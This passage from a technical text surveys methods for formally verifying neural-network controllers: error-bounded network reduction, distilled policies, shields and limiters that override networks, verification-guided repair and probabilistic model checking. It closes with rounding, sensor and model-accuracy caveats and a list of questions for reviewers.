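A fuzzy rule base could do the same by giving each consequent a range. The four-rule surrogate of the toy car network always brakes at least as hard as the network, and at most 0.03 harder. Widening its consequents downwards, to 0.61–0.64, 0.97–1.00, 0.37–0.40 and 0.61–0.64, gives a band that always contains the network's output. An upper limit on braking that holds for the original rules therefore holds for the network without any margin, but a lower limit needs a margin of 0.03. For a large network, the hard part is proving that the output stays inside the band.

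Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, build the bound into the simplification. Their method works through the network layer by layer:

1. Calculate the range of each unit's output for the given set of inputs.
2. Group units whose outputs stay close to the same value.
3. Delete each group and add the range of its total contribution to the next layer.

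Suppose two sigmoid units always output between 0.97 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 0.94 and 1.03 to the next layer's sum. The method replaces both units with an unknown number in that range. The reduced network's possible outputs therefore include every output of the original, so a proof that the reduced network is safe also applies to the original. A violation in the reduced network may be a false alarm, in which case the method replaces fewer units and tries again, if necessary until it reaches the original network.

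Pruning and other common compression methods also shrink a network, but without a formal error bound. In tests on images of handwritten digits, Ladner and Althoff kept only 5 to 15% of the neurons in three networks and could still verify every image, though each pixel could vary by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a ReLU network with six layers of 200 units, raising the allowed variation from 0.001 to 0.005 increased the share of neurons kept from 29% to 56%. Safety properties of controllers often cover much wider input ranges, so the reduction may be smaller.

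The reduced network is valid only for the set of inputs used to build it and its subsets. In a closed loop, a verifier can still reuse one reduced network over many steps. For example, once a quadrotor has settled near its target height, the verifier can build the network for a slightly enlarged set of states and use it until the computed states leave that set.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, bound a different error, the gap between the real environment and a finite model of it. They start with a neural policy in an environment with unknown equations and use the policy's recorded runs to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a short code. This produces the finite model and a distilled policy for it, which a model checker such as PRISM can then analyse.

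The engineers measure two errors, the average difference in rewards and the average distance between the predicted and actual probabilities of the next state. For example, if the model gives two next states probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the true values are 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.1. This distance is averaged over the states that the policy visits, so a state that makes up one visit in 10,000 adds at most 0.0001 to the error, even if the model is completely wrong there. The engineers also estimate both errors from samples, so the bounds hold only with high probability.

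This is much more than a fidelity score, but the guarantee covers only the distilled policy, not the original network. Engineers therefore have to run the distilled policy, together with the learned functions that translate real states and actions into the model's codes and back.

### Letting verified rules override the network

A limiter can enforce an error bound that would be hard to prove. For the water tank, it could keep the network's pump setting within 0.2 of the setting the three rules give. The invariant from the previous section then holds whatever the network outputs, so nobody has to analyse the network.

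The drawback is that the network can never depart from the rules by more than 0.2, even when a larger change would be safe and useful. If the output limit is fixed, an engineer could cap the output directly, without the rules. The rules are more useful when the safe range depends on the state, as it does for the tank.

For policies that choose from a list of actions, the equivalent device is a *shield*. It runs the network's action if that action belongs to a set of safe actions and replaces it otherwise. This gives a guarantee for the whole run under four conditions:

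- The run starts in a state from which some sequence of actions can keep the system safe.
- An action counts as safe only if every state it could lead to also has a safe action.
- The shield finds a replacement before the next action is due.
- The readings and the environment model are correct.

Blocking only the actions that cause an immediate accident does not meet the second condition. In the car-following example, full braking reduces the closing speed by 8 m/s every second. At a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the car can coast for a second without a collision. But the gap is then 20 m, and stopping the approach takes 25 m even with full braking, so the shield has to intervene a second earlier, when the gap is still 40 m.

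The replacement action must also be proved safe over time. At a gap of 26 m and a closing speed of 20 m/s, full braking would prevent a collision, but the two car rules would not, because they need about 28 m. A rule base verified only for single decisions can therefore be an unsafe fallback.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, change the controller in advance to avoid intervening at run time. Their controllers divide the state space into boxes and assign one action to each, like a table of rules without blending. Their method, ReachECO, computes a set that contains every reachable state. If it finds a possible violation, it tries other actions in the step before, and if none of them works, it goes back another step. It changes the action only in the boxes where it needs to. The researchers prove that any controller it returns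 as repaired is safe for the checked number of steps, or for all time if the set of reachable states stops growing.

For cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five controllers for runs of any length. In the smaller version of the task, repairs took an average of 163 seconds when ReachECO kept no record of states from which a collision is unavoidable, 29 seconds when it recorded them along the way, and 3 seconds when the researchers supplied the exact set of them. The repairs raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. None of the controllers that the researchers retrained with another method, STLGym, was safe in every test run.

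In another task, a car controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 simulations but failed verification. ReachECO changed 39 boxes, and the controller passed. The changed boxes may contain a rare failure that the simulations missed, or the computed set may have been too large. Kresse and colleagues do not know which, but the repaired controller is safe in either case. The method has worked only for systems with few state variables, and searching many steps ahead can be slow.

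Overriding a network can also leave the agent stuck. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues added a wall to the taxi's grid after training. Whenever the network's action would have driven the taxi into the wall, the shield substituted an arbitrary action, and the taxi made no progress. Their own controller, which had access to the trees, got past the wall. Shielding also requires running the network at every step, which may take more computing power than a small on-board computer has.

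### Querying the network in every state

If the environment has finitely many states, engineers may not need a surrogate. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that runs the network in the starting state, adds every state that its action could lead to, and repeats this from each new state until no more appear. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability of an event such as an accident. The network can have any architecture, because the tool only needs its output in each state.

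Following one policy also makes the model smaller. In a task with one agent and two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the full model has about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. With the network choosing the actions, 29 million transitions remained. COOL-MC built this model in 52 minutes, and Storm checked it in under four. An 11 × 11 grid also worked, but 12 × 12 failed. The three positions have six coordinates, so however simple the policy is, an n × n grid has n⁶ states, and doubling the grid's width multiplies the number of states by 64.

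In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a network with four layers of 512 units that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The patient model has 717 states and comes from the records of about 17,000 patients. Storm calculated a survival probability of 87.51% for the best possible policy and 63.3% for the worst. The network reached 87.51%. A shield had replaced the network's suboptimal actions during training, but Gross checked the finished network without the shield, so the result does not depend on those replacements.

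The network is therefore optimal in this model, but it seems to have learned a questionable shortcut. In 93.4% of the states, the input that most influenced its choice was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, not a measure of the patient's condition. Gross warns that such a policy may fail to generalise. The check also covers only the centre of each group of similar patients. A real patient's measurements lie between these centres, where the network may choose a different dose.

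### What every remedy still assumes

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but controllers round their results. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of x/(1 + |x|), an activation function in some neural networks. In exact arithmetic, it never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029, so a proof of monotonicity in exact arithmetic doesn't hold for the program.

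Some software verifiers analyse the program's own arithmetic, but they are not yet dependable for neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong.

One advantage of a small rule base is that an engineer can bound its rounding error by hand. Each 32-bit operation in the cart controller introduces a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and there are few operations, so the total error stays below one millionth. The output limit proved earlier holds with a margin of 0.2, so rounding cannot break it. Rounding can still break properties that have no margin, such as monotonicity.

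Proofs also assume that inputs stay inside the checked range. If a faulty scale factor gives the cart controller e = 4 and v = 4, and the code does not limit its inputs, the formula gives a push of +0.8, which drives a cart that is already far to the right further right. Replacing out-of-range readings with the nearest allowed value prevents this, but a closed-loop proof still does not cover a cart that has actually left the range.

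Sensors can be wrong within the range too. If the car's sensor reports a closing speed 2 m/s too low, the two car rules may brake less than the 0.8 required at the true speed. To allow for this error, the engineer must check readings from 14 m/s upwards instead of 16 m/s, and the property then fails. COOL-MC can handle an imprecise sensor in a similar way. For a taxi that cannot measure its fuel exactly, Gross and colleagues group neighbouring fuel levels and allow every action that the network would choose for any level in the group. Storm then calculates the best and worst possible results.

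A closed-loop proof applies to the real system only to the extent that its model of the environment is accurate. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the route is used by forklifts, which never appeared in the training data. Delgrange notes that many shielding methods need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, which is least likely to exist in a changing environment.

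Finally, the requirement may be wrong. An ordinary synthesis method, which has no trees to follow, can produce a taxi controller that always visits the gas station on time but never collects a passenger. Similarly, the StarCraft tank obeyed its rule but lost the mission.

### Questions for a reviewer

The statement that somebody has verified a policy leaves most of these points open. A reviewer should ask:

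1. Does the proof concern the controller that runs or a surrogate? If it concerns a surrogate, who proved the bound between the two, and for which inputs?
2. Has anyone pruned, rounded, retrained or limited the controller since the check?
3. What does the property say as a formula, and could a useless or dangerous controller satisfy it?
4. Does it cover one decision or a whole run? If a run, how many steps, and from which starting states?
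5. How many checks ended in "unknown" or ran out of time?
6. Which steps of the argument are proofs, and which are estimates from samples?
7. Is the safety margin larger than the possible rounding error?
8. What does the controller do with a reading outside the checked range, and how large a sensor error does the proof allow?
9. Where does the environment model come from, and what does it leave out?
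10. If a shield overrides the network, what proves that it always has a safe action left?
11. Does the same check catch a fault that somebody plants on purpose?
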